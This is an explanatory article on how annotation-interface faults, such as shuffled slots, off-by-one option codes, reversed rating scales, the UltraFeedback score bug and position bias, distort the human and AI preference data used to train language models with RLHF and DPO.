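# Annotation-interface errors in the human preference data used to train AI models

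## How a person's choice becomes training data

Developers train AI language models partly on human preferences. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and software stores the pick. Training on many thousands of these picks makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response people favoured. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning an objective from people's feedback during training, whereas older methods need an engineer to write a reward formula in advance.

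Each item of data is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The annotation interface is the screen that shows the two responses and the software that records the annotator's choice. A tired annotator makes occasional labeling errors, but a fault in the interface can distort thousands of labels in the same direction because all annotators use the same screen and software.

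There is little public evidence about interface faults in preference data. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that collecting this data is among the most opaque parts of the process, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Anyone studying interface faults therefore relies on related evidence, such as simulated label flips, feedback from AI judges, or annotation of other kinds of data.

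### From the screen to the file

A comparison starts with a prompt. A language model answers it twice, and the two responses differ because the model picks each word with some randomness. Sometimes two different models supply one response each.

Researchers most often use Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, and at each of the model's turns the screen showed two replies. The worker picked one and the conversation continued from there, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The dataset grew to roughly 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 about helpfulness and 44,000 about harm. When Anthropic first reviewed its workforce, around 20 workers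 had produced some 80% of the data. The company vetted these workers by the quality of their writing and did not check their labels.

Before anyone can choose, the software has to give each response a position on the screen, such as left or right. For example, *Human Preferences collection for RLHF* is a template for Label Studio, a widely used annotation program. The project owner loads a file in which each item has a prompt, an "answer1" and an "answer2". The screen displays the prompt above two boxes, with answer1 in the first and answer2 in the second. The template doesn't shuffle the answers, so an owner who worries about position bias (a tendency to prefer whatever appears in a particular position) has to shuffle them within each item before loading the file.

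When the annotator clicks, the software usually stores the position of the chosen response. In the documentation of another annotation tool, Potato's *Pairwise Comparison Annotation*, a click on the left-hand tile produces a record containing only "selection": "A". If the project uses a slider, the record holds a number, which is negative if the annotator preferred the left item. Neither record identifies which response was on the left.

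A later step has to match the recorded choice to the answer texts. Data-Juicer, a toolkit for preparing training data, does this for Label Studio projects with its `data_juicer.ops.mapper.annotation.human_preference_annotation_mapper` module. The module's settings tie the left choice to answer1 and the right choice to answer2. After the annotator has answered, the module adds two fields to the item, "chosen" and "rejected". Everything that later uses these fields depends on the settings matching the arrangement of answers the annotator saw on the screen.

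Some releases keep more information about each comparison. OpenAI published the data for *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, its paper on summarizing Reddit posts, in records that hold the competing summaries, a field reading "choice": 1, a coded worker name, a batch name and a confidence score. The reader still has to know whether the count starts at zero or one to tell which summary the 1 refers to. A file that only marks responses as chosen or rejected has no field for the slot, the worker or the batch.

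The export also discards how strongly the worker preferred a reply. Workers recorded this on the HH-RLHF screen, using what Lambert describes as an eight-point scale with no midpoint. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight as two-way choices. For the harm data, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, and their instructions told them to pick the *more harmful* reply. Their screen was nearly identical to the one for the helpfulness task, but a click had the opposite meaning, so the software has to record the clicked reply as the rejected one to train a model toward harmlessness.

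### From the file to the model

In the standard method the pairs first train a reward model, a model that gives any response a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. The reward model often starts as a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt:

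P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both does not change the result.

Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to making this loss small on average over all pairs:

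loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. Under the formula, the probability that a person prefers A is σ(1), about 0.73. If the record lists A as chosen, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If a fault has reversed the record, the margin becomes −1, the probability of the recorded choice falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

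The slope of the loss determines how strongly each record changes the scores, and its size equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome that was not recorded. The correct record pushes the two scores further apart with a strength of 0.27, while the reversed record pushes them together with a strength of 0.73, about 2.7 times as much. A wrong label therefore has the largest effect on pairs that the model had already learned to rank correctly.

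Once the reward model is trained, the annotators' pairs are no longer used. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this split practical because developers can test the reward model by itself and the language model can learn from material that nobody has labelled. Learning from unlabelled material also spreads errors further, because an error in the reward model affects scores for responses that no annotator compared.

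Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. Their starting point is a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the best language model under the drift penalty has a known form, and one can turn that form round to express the reward through the language model:

r(response) = β · log [P(response) / P₀(response)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

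P is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and P₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference goes directly into the Bradley-Terry loss. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with extra weight on pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label, so the arithmetic of the reversed record also applies here. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training. The method also removes the stage at which a developer would normally test a reward model before using it for anything else, although the implicit scores are still easy to compute.

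An AI model can take the annotator's place. In Agno's *Preference data for RLHF*, a guide from the maker of a software framework for AI agents, the judge is a language model told to return "A", "B" or "tie". A further step converts the winner into chosen and rejected, as it would with a person's choice. Other datasets begin from ratings. For UltraFeedback, a large set of AI judgements, Lambert describes a procedure that takes the highest-rated response as chosen and pairs it with a random lower-rated one. People outside the companies don't know how much of the data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI judges. A bug in the rejoining step would damage both kinds of data in the same way. It is much less safe to assume that findings about how a screen sways human readers also apply to AI judges.

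### Kinds of error, and disagreement

Researchers classify label errors by what the probability of an error depends on. Under uniform noise, every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, independently of the others. This is the easiest kind to simulate. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which tests a training method meant for noisy preferences, swaps the chosen and rejected responses in each pair with a fixed probability (5%, 10%, 20% or 30%).

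Class-conditional noise depends on the true label. For example, if the two possible labels are "left is better" and "right is better" and the screen opens with the left option already selected, annotators who move on too quickly will turn some "right" answers into "left" ones, but never the reverse. This pattern is hard to see after export because every row has the same chosen-and-rejected form. A researcher could sort the rows back into their two classes only if the file recorded which side of the screen each response appeared on.

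Instance-dependent noise is label error whose probability varies from example to example. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, consider it typical of preference data because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. They write ρ(x) for the probability that the label of example x is wrong and show that the expected training loss on x is the loss against the true label, weighted by 1 − ρ(x), plus the loss against the wrong label, weighted by ρ(x). An average over the dataset can hide a high error rate on one type of task. If one task type makes up a twelfth of the data, 60% of its labels are reversed and all other labels are correct, the flip rate (the share of all pairs whose label is the reverse of the intended one) is only 5%, but wrong labels get more weight than right ones in the training loss on that task type.

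People usually mean uniform noise when they speak of random label noise. Class-conditional and instance-dependent noise are systematic whenever the error depends on something identifiable. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) also separates uniform from non-uniform noise, though it deals with comparisons of an agent's behaviour rather than of text. Interface errors can depend on things other than the example's text, such as the slot in which a response appeared and the version of the software running that day.

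Disagreement between annotators is not in itself an error. If one annotator prefers the blunt reply and another the gentle one, and the software stores both choices correctly, the data contains two different labels and no error. Two annotators can also agree while a fault reverses both of their answers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes by participants or administrators as noise, which better procedures can remove, but treats disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experiences as signal worth keeping. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier language research that reached a similar view and traced disagreement to ambiguous wording and differing values as well as to mistakes.

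Annotators often disagree about which response is better. In MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four human annotators each, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students relabel 720 items from HH-RLHF, with two students per item. The two gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. The students also rated each response separately on a scale from 1 to 5. They mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats, and the correlation between the two patterns of disagreement was only 0.2. Few items were ambiguous under every condition, so some of what looks like a difference in taste depends on how the question is asked.

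Some answers fall between error and disagreement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers express no preference at all, because people asked to choose will produce an answer on the spot from whatever cues are available. They found that the inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The software may have stored all of those answers correctly. Whether they count as errors depends on how one defines the intended label, and a person with no settled view may not have one.

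### How noisy the data is

The broadest recent estimate comes from Pan and colleagues, who ran Cleanlab, a program that searches for suspicious labels, over five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
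| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Nobody has confirmed that the flagged labels are wrong. The gap between the top three rows and the bottom two also looks too wide for careless workers to explain. The 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF are about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, which suggests that the analysis judged each response by itself, as good or bad. That would likely explain the gap, because "chosen" only means better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert stresses, and both responses in a pair may be poor. A program that checks whether chosen responses are good in absolute terms will flag many correct labels. For the three datasets with low shares, the analysis used scores that do apply to single responses. The 39% is therefore weak evidence about the flip rate in HH-RLHF and no evidence about its interface.

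The other figure cited for HH-RLHF is an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. It comes from the original paper, in which Bai and colleagues call it poor. The figure is based on only about 320 test examples, and they suspect the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. For comparison, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

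Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so 63% is not far above chance. Converting this agreement rate into an error rate requires assumptions. If the researchers were always right, the workers were wrong on 37% of the examples. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each group was wrong on about 25%. If every disagreement reflected a difference in judgement rather than a mistake, the error rate was zero.

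*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with the programmed reward in two simulated robot-control tasks and finds that they contradict it in 60% and 55% of pairs. The paper treats this as very noisy labelling. But inattention alone would produce a rate of at most about half, which is what random choices would give. If the excess is more than sampling error, either people judged by some standard other than the programmed reward, or something reversed labels before they were saved. Determining which happened would require comparing the stored labels with a record of what each annotator saw and clicked.

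## When the stored label is not the answer the annotator gave

A recording fault is a defect that makes the stored label differ from the annotator's answer, even though the annotator clicked the intended button. The documented cases come from AI feedback, evaluations of language systems and the labelling of program code. There appears to be no public case in which software swapped the labels of a human preference dataset. For such data, the effects described below are inferred from how the tools store answers, and nobody has measured how often they occur.

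A transition matrix describes what a fault does to the answers. Each row stands for an answer the annotator gave and each column for a label in the file. A cell holds the probability that the answer in its row becomes the label in its column. For a choice between responses A and B:

| Annotator's answer | Stored as "A better" | Stored as "B better" |
|---|---|---|
| A better | 1 − a | a |
| B better | b | 1 − b |

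With sound software, a and b are both zero. If annotators prefer A in a share p of the pairs, the flip rate is p·a + (1 − p)·b. The quantity 1 − a − b measures how much of the annotators' opinion the labels preserve. It equals the chance of an "A better" label after an A answer minus the chance of that label after a B answer. At 1, every label is correct. At 0, the labels carry no information because their odds don't depend on the annotator's answer. At −1, every label is the reverse of the answer, and swapping the two columns restores the file.

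### Shuffled slots

Many projects show the two responses in random order so that position bias does not favour one source. The software must undo the shuffle before it saves the winner. Suppose the owner of a Label Studio project shuffles the answers before loading them and later matches the annotators' clicks, by item number, to the unshuffled file. Every click on the first box counts for answer1, even on items where answer2 was in that box. About half the items kept their order and have correct labels, and the rest have reversed labels. Both a and b equal 0.5, so 1 − a − b is zero.

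Such a file doesn't show which response people preferred, but it can still contain their position bias. If annotators click the first box 55% of the time because it comes first, answer1 wins 55% of the comparisons. If answer1 always came from the same model, that model appears to lead, which is the error the owner shuffled the responses to prevent.

A constant swap is easier to repair. If the screen always puts answer2 first while the export assumes the opposite order, a and b both equal 1 and one line of code corrects every label. Partial faults are harder to deal with. A software update that loses the mapping for a fifth of the items reverses about a tenth of all labels. This looks like 10% noise across the whole file, although the labels in the affected fifth are worthless.

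A tutorial from Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, uses an AI judge to clean preference data. Its `shuffle_and_track` function puts the chosen and rejected responses in random order and keeps a list of which is which. Anyone who loses that list before reading the judge's ratings ends up with a file in which about half the preferences are reversed.

### Option codes and rating scales

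Some programs count from zero and others from one. Suppose a file stores 0 for A and 1 for B, but the programmer who reads it thinks the codes start at one and subtracts one from each. The code for B becomes 0, which selects A. The code for A becomes −1. In Python, the language of most machine-learning work, −1 selects the last item in a list, which here is B. Every label is reversed, and no error message appears.

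The opposite mistake occurs when the file stores 1 and 2 but the program counts from zero. An answer for A is then read as B, and an answer for B points past the end of the list, which normally stops the program. If the programmer has set it to skip faulty rows, however, all the B answers disappear and every remaining label is wrong.

Shifts also have odd effects when there are more than two options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, people picked the best of four continuations of a text. No such shift occurred there, but if it had, a neighbouring continuation would have been recorded as the winner. A best-of-four choice implies three comparisons, each between the winner and one of the others. After a shift, one of the three contradicts the annotator, and the other two compare continuations the annotator never ranked against each other.

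For a five-point scale, let 1 mean "A much better", 2 "A slightly better", 3 "equal", 4 "B slightly better" and 5 "B much better". Storing the scale in reverse gives this matrix:

| Annotator's answer | Stored 1 | Stored 2 | Stored 3 | Stored 4 | Stored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

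A shift of one point upward, in software that caps the result at 5, gives this one:

| Annotator's answer | Stored 1 | Stored 2 | Stored 3 | Stored 4 | Stored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that in 100 comparisons, the answers 1 to 5 occur 15, 25, 20, 25 and 15 times. Reversal flips all 80 preferences and leaves the 20 ties unchanged. The total for each point on the scale stays the same, so a chart of the ratings looks normal. The shift flips no preferences, but it converts 25 slight preferences for A into ties and 20 ties into slight preferences for B. If the developer then drops the ties, 60 of the remaining 75 pairs favour B, although the annotators were evenly split. A flip rate would not reflect this damage because none of the 75 labels reverses the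 annotator's answer.

The one-point shift matters less when annotators rate each response separately and the developer pairs the higher-rated response with the lower-rated one. Adding a point to both ratings leaves their difference unchanged, except that a 4 and a 5 now tie at 5, the top of the scale. A reversed scale still swaps the preferred and rejected responses in every such pair.

In an example from Potato's documentation, annotators use a slider to rate how much better A is than B, but negative numbers mean that A is better. The annotator is unlikely to make a mistake, because the left end of the slider is labeled "A is much better". But a colleague who later receives only the question and a column of numbers could reasonably take −2 to mean that A was worse.

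### The UltraFeedback score bug

UltraFeedback contains the best-documented recording fault in preference data, though its annotator was an AI model, GPT-4. For each of about 63,000 prompts, GPT-4 rated responses from several other models on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score out of ten. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, used the overall scores to decide which responses to treat as preferred when training its model Zephyr-7B-beta.

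In November 2023, Argilla was preparing its own model, Notus, from the same data. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, the staff sorted the examples by the score of the chosen response and saw that the quality of the responses at the top of the list did not match their scores. They then displayed GPT-4's written critique beside each score and found scathing critiques next to scores of 10. An Argilla developer, dvsrepo (2023), wrote in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that responses that had earned the lowest score, 1 or less, appeared in the data with a 10, an 8.0 or a 7.5.

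Those numbers would fit a simple mistake in which code multiplies every score of 1 or below by ten, perhaps to convert grades such as 0.8 out of 1. Such code would turn 0.75 into 7.5, 0.8 into 8 and 1 into 10. The repair that dvsrepo proposed, dividing the affected scores by ten, is consistent with this explanation.

In a transition matrix for this fault, the rows for 1 and 10 both lead to the column for 10, so a stored 10 may be a true 10 or a true 1, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. Anyone who knows that a scale was reversed can undo the reversal, because it keeps every answer distinct. Argilla could tell the true 10s from the true 1s only because the dataset had kept the critiques.

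To find the bad scores, a colleague of dvsrepo ran a program that judges whether a text sounds positive or negative over the critiques of the top-scored responses. About 1,800 responses with a score of 10 had negative critiques. The program made some mistakes, such as giving a 99% positive rating to a critique that told the model it had "provided no output". But across the 9,964 responses at the top of the scale, higher scores still went with more negative critiques, with a correlation of −0.60. Argilla estimated that there were roughly 2,000 problem examples.

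Argilla avoided the faulty field for Notus by building its preference pairs from the average of the four aspect ratings. According to a revision of the Notus model card by dvilasuero, the Hugging Face team ran an extra experiment to validate this approach. UltraFeedback's maintainers repaired the overall scores in December 2023. Their first release had 2,628 responses with an overall score of 10. They changed the score to 1 where the aspect ratings averaged 2 or less, kept the 10 where the average was above 4, and re-graded the rest.

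*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a much larger figure, stating without a source that the scoring bug caused the corrected ratings to pick a different preferred response in nearly half of all examples. This matches a count in Argilla's announcement, where the highest-rated response changed in around 30,000 of 63,000 examples, or 48%. But Argilla was comparing two scoring rules, the overall score and the average of the four aspect ratings. Even if all 2,000 faulty scores changed the winner, the bug would account for only about 7% of those 30,000 changes, and the other 28,000 would have occurred with correctly recorded scores.

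Two sound rules can easily disagree this often when several responses to a prompt are of similar quality. Argilla did not treat the 30,000 changes as corrected errors either, and did not settle which rule would work better once the scores were right. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) adds that reducing four ratings to one verdict requires choosing between helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict. The better estimate of how many examples the bug affected is therefore 2,000 out of 63,000, about 3%.

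Those 3% of labels were unusually harmful because Zephyr's rule selected the highest-scored response, so a response that GPT-4 had rated as useless became the chosen one. The errors were also systematic. Argilla noticed that chosen responses with higher overall scores tended to come from weaker models, which would make sense if weaker models produced more of the responses that deserved a 1. Notus scored 91.42% on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares responses, against 90.60% for Zephyr, but 7.30 against Zephyr's 7.34 on another test, MT-Bench. These results cannot isolate the effect of fixing the bug, because Notus also used a different scoring rule from Zephyr for all the other prompts.

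### Questions that ask for the worse response

For Anthropic's harm data, workers picked the more harmful reply, so their choices had to be deliberately reversed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a companion paper on that work, explains that the resulting preference model gives lower scores to more harmful replies.

If a programmer forgot the reversal, a and b would equal 1 for all the harm comparisons and 0 for the helpfulness comparisons. That would make 44,000 of the 162,000 labels in the combined file wrong, or 27%. There is no sign that this happened. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on both kinds of data were much less harmful than models trained on helpfulness data alone, which would be hard to explain if the harm labels were wrong.

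One result from Bai and colleagues could mislead someone checking for reversed labels. Preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on the harm comparisons, as did models trained mainly on harmlessness on the helpfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues attribute these scores to a real conflict between the two goals, since a refusal can be harmless and unhelpful at once, but scores below 50% usually suggest swapped labels. The annotator's click also determined which reply continued the conversation, and that choice should not be reversed along with the label. Because annotators picked the more harmful reply, the harm conversations got worse as they went on, even though each picked reply was labeled "rejected".

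Two reversals cancel out, so if one programmer inverts the harm answers in the export and another inverts them again in the training code, the harmful replies count as preferred. Likewise, if a file is correct only because two accidental reversals cancelled out, removing just one of them makes the labels wrong. Developers therefore have to trace the meaning of "chosen" through every step. A mistake can enter late in the process. The documentation for torchtune, PyTorch's library for training language models, describes a setting called `column_map` that specifies which column holds the chosen conversations and which holds the rejected ones. Swapping the two names would reverse every preference in the dataset without changing the stored data.

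OpenAI had a sign error even later in the process while working on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The model then learned to write what the paper calls "maximally bad output". The stored human labels stayed correct, but training rewarded the opposite of what the annotators preferred.

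### Wrong texts and lost answers

A label can also be wrong because the annotator saw a different text from the one recorded. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, describe a script that set up such a mismatch. They work on a project in which 20 laboratories repeat published experiments where people judge the output of language systems. These experiments measure the quality of the systems, and their data is not used for training. The project systematically selected six experiments from papers published between 2018 and 2022 and found flaws in all six.

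The six flawed experiments did not all have recording faults. Two had coding errors and a third had a badly designed form. The flaws in these three, half the sample, could have altered what the annotators saw or what the researchers recorded. In the other three, researchers misreported numbers, published workers' identities or improperly excluded participants' answers.

The script was supposed to load human-written texts and the output of four systems. In the simplified version that Thomson and colleagues print, one line assigns system 2's file to system 3, so workers would have seen system 2's output twice and never seen system 3's. According to the paper, the experimenters said that the code they ran did not contain this mistake and that they introduced it later while documenting their work. If they remember correctly, no worker saw the wrong texts, although Reiter's blog post about the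 paper, *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, lists showing workers the wrong texts among the bugs the project found.

With five sources, the same slip in a preference project would affect four of the ten possible pairings, the ones that include system 3. In one of these, system 2 is paired with its own text under system 3's name, so the annotator compares a text with itself and can only guess. In the other three, the annotator gives a sensible answer about system 2, and the effect on the training data depends on the export. If the export copies the texts shown on the screen, the training pair is sound and only the system's name is wrong. If it fetches system 3's texts from their own file, the label is attached to a response that the annotator never read.

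Wu reports a related error in an experiment with AI judges. In one condition, the prompt was meant to state correctly which response the judge had preferred and then put social pressure on the judge. For the first two of fifteen models, the code applied the pressure but misstated the judge's choice. Wu corrected the code for the other thirteen and left the first two out of the main result for that condition.

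According to Potato's documentation, if the program cannot find two texts in the data, it displays the answer buttons with nothing to compare. One common cause is a field in the wrong format, which triggers a warning in the browser's console, but annotators have no reason to open it. A project that requires an answer before the next item would then collect answers that aren't based on any text.

Answers can also overwrite one another. In one of the experiments that Thomson and colleagues examined, annotators marked factual errors in texts, and a program stored each error under its game and sentence number. When a sentence contained two errors, the second replaced the first. In the paper's small example, four annotations become three. Preference data would lose answers in the same way if a program stored them under the pair number alone. If three annotators judged each pair, the program would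 keep only the last answer it received.

A similar collision probably caused the largest documented fault in a human labelling tool. For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), participants labelled lines of code that developers had added or deleted. The researchers discovered afterwards that their software could corrupt labels where an added and a deleted line had overlapping line numbers, as happens when a developer edits a single line. The fault potentially affected 28,827 lines, about 10% of the data. The label error was systematic because the risk depended on the kind of edit.

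The researchers kept the labels that the bug could not have affected and asked participants to redo the rest, which took from late November 2020 to mid-January 2021. They then deleted any labels that were still uncorrected. This reduced the number of fully labelled issues by 679, and a final round of relabelling recovered 636 of them. Agreement among the participants who corrected their data hardly changed, so measuring agreement would have done little to reveal the bug.

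Sometimes the form's design causes answers to be recorded incorrectly. One of the experiments in Thomson and colleagues' sample asked participants to count the sentences in a text and type one score for each, separated by commas. Observers saw people enter two scores for three sentences. If the missing score belongs to the first sentence, both remaining scores are matched to the wrong sentences, and nothing in the file shows which score is missing.

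### The gap in the record for human preferences

Argilla's tutorial on cleaning Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset loads 12,859 pairs and has an AI judge rate both responses in each. It then marks every pair as "tie", "swapped" or "unchanged". "Swapped" means that the judge gave a higher rating to the response the dataset lists as rejected, and the code then exchanges the two. This shows that the judge disagreed with the label, but it does not show that any software had mixed up Intel's columns. The labels also did not come from human clicks that a fault could have altered.

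The lack of a publicly reported case in human preference data is only weak evidence that these faults are rare, because researchers seldom publish corrections of this kind. Thomson and colleagues learned from staff at a leading journal in their field that, between 2013 and 2022, it had published only one correction of a flaw in how an experiment was run. When their project asked authors for the information needed to repeat an experiment, only 13% were able and willing to provide it. Reiter points out that reviewers are also poorly placed to find such faults, because they usually cannot see the code or try the interface.

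Thomson and colleagues cite a review of trials submitted to an anaesthesia journal, which identified flaws in 44% of the trials that came with individual patient data and in 2% of those that did not. For preference data, the equivalent would be a log of what each annotator saw and clicked. The bug trackers of annotation tools may also contain cases that no paper has mentioned. Developers would tend to catch the most dramatic faults privately, since a model trained on fully reversed labels behaves badly enough for somebody to investigate. They could much more easily overlook a fault that reversed the labels for only one task type or one week's work.

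## How layout and display change the judgement itself

A display fault is a defect or design choice that changes the annotator's judgement through what the screen shows, hides or suggests. The software still stores exactly what the annotator clicked, so comparing the stored labels with a log of clicks won't reveal the fault.

The evidence below includes a figure from human preference data for only one of these effects, position bias. The other evidence comes from AI judges, from people who labelled single tweets, images or prompts, and from one early robotics experiment. Effects without any measurements are inferences from how the screens work.

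### The slot a response gets

Position bias helps whichever response is in the favoured slot. Shuffling the responses stops the bias from favouring one source, although some individual labels will still be wrong. If a project always loads a new model's response as answer2 in the unshuffled Label Studio template, the new model gets whatever advantage the second box has. The reward model has no information about slots, so it will learn from the extra wins to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, such as its length or tone.

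Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five human annotators judge most pairs of responses. The annotators rated each response separately on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call them equally good. The researchers averaged the three most similar preference ratings for each pair and rounded the result.

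Response 2 won 41.6% of the pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%, while the other 22% averaged out to no preference. Slight preferences account for most of the 5.1-percentage-point gap, with 18.5% of pairs slightly favouring Response 2 and 14.8% slightly favouring Response 1. A response's position should matter most in these pairs, because an annotator who sees little difference but has to choose will fall back on other cues.

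Wang and colleagues offer two explanations and could not tell which was right. Annotators may have favoured the response they read last (a recency effect), or stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, with Response 2 scoring higher in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%. This is consistent with the second responses being better, but annotators could see both responses when they gave these ratings, so reading order could have affected the ratings too. Showing the same pairs in both orders would settle the question, because a recency effect would favour whichever response came second.

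Wang and colleagues considered their gap small compared with the 2023 figures they cited for the position bias of AI judges. Some newer judges are much closer to the human result. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) gave 27,734 pairs with randomly assigned slots to three models from 2025.

| Who chose | Share of choices that went to the second response |
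|---|---|
| People, in the data of Wang and colleagues, without the pairs that averaged to zero | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% |

Two of the three models leaned toward the second slot about as much as the people did. The comparison is rough, because the human figure may partly reflect a real difference in quality between the two slots, which random assignment rules out for the models. Wedgwood and colleagues assigned the slots after people had voted, so their report that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time doesn't measure human position bias.

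*Direct Advantage Regression*, a 2025 paper on training with AI feedback, also found a bias toward the second slot in AI labels. The labels agreed with the human choice 63.03% of the time when the human favourite came first and 69.30% when it came second. If half the pairs had each arrangement and the AI always picked a winner, it would choose the second slot about 53% of the time.

Other AI judges lean towards the first response. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured it on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, which is compatible with no bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs, some with older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The judges chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, and in the median run the order decided the winner for 40% of the items. In two runs of the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first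 text 11% and 49% of the time.

A developer can't measure one judge's bias and assume that another judge shares it. A judge who picks the first response about 50% of the time overall may still be influenced by position, because the judge can favour the first slot on some items and the second on others. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), AI judges show the strongest position bias when the responses are close in quality. The human data shows the same pattern, but the cause could be different.

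### Starting positions and suggested answers

An annotator with no strong view may leave the controls as they are, which favours any preselected response. If a comparison slider starts in the middle and the annotator submits without moving it, the software may record a tie, which helps the weaker response. A slider that starts at one end favours the response at that end.

When annotators rate each response separately, a slider that starts at 50 on a 100-point scale pulls hasty ratings toward 50, which lowers the scores of good responses and raises those of poor ones. The better response will usually still score higher, but by a smaller margin. If a developer keeps only pairs with a large gap between the ratings, the slider's starting position also changes which pairs enter the training data.

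Some scores of 50 in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, could have come from a slider that started in the middle and was never moved. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the dataset for cases where the same person had scored an identical answer very differently on separate occasions. Four of the examples they print include a score of exactly 50. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, and another rated the same reply to a thank-you message at 100 and 50. These annotators may instead have deliberately picked a round number. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases by their content and did not test the effect of a starting point.

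A suggested answer can influence annotators more than a starting position because it looks like advice. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) expected more projects to have language models propose labels for people to review. They warned that reviewers may rely too heavily on the proposals, and cited earlier work on confirmation bias among people who listed housing units for surveys. In preference data, this reliance would lead reviewers to choose the model's suggested response more often. If the model tends to pick long answers, more of the supposedly human labels will favour long answers. Reviewers will also appear to agree with the model more often, which could persuade the developer that the model is a good judge.

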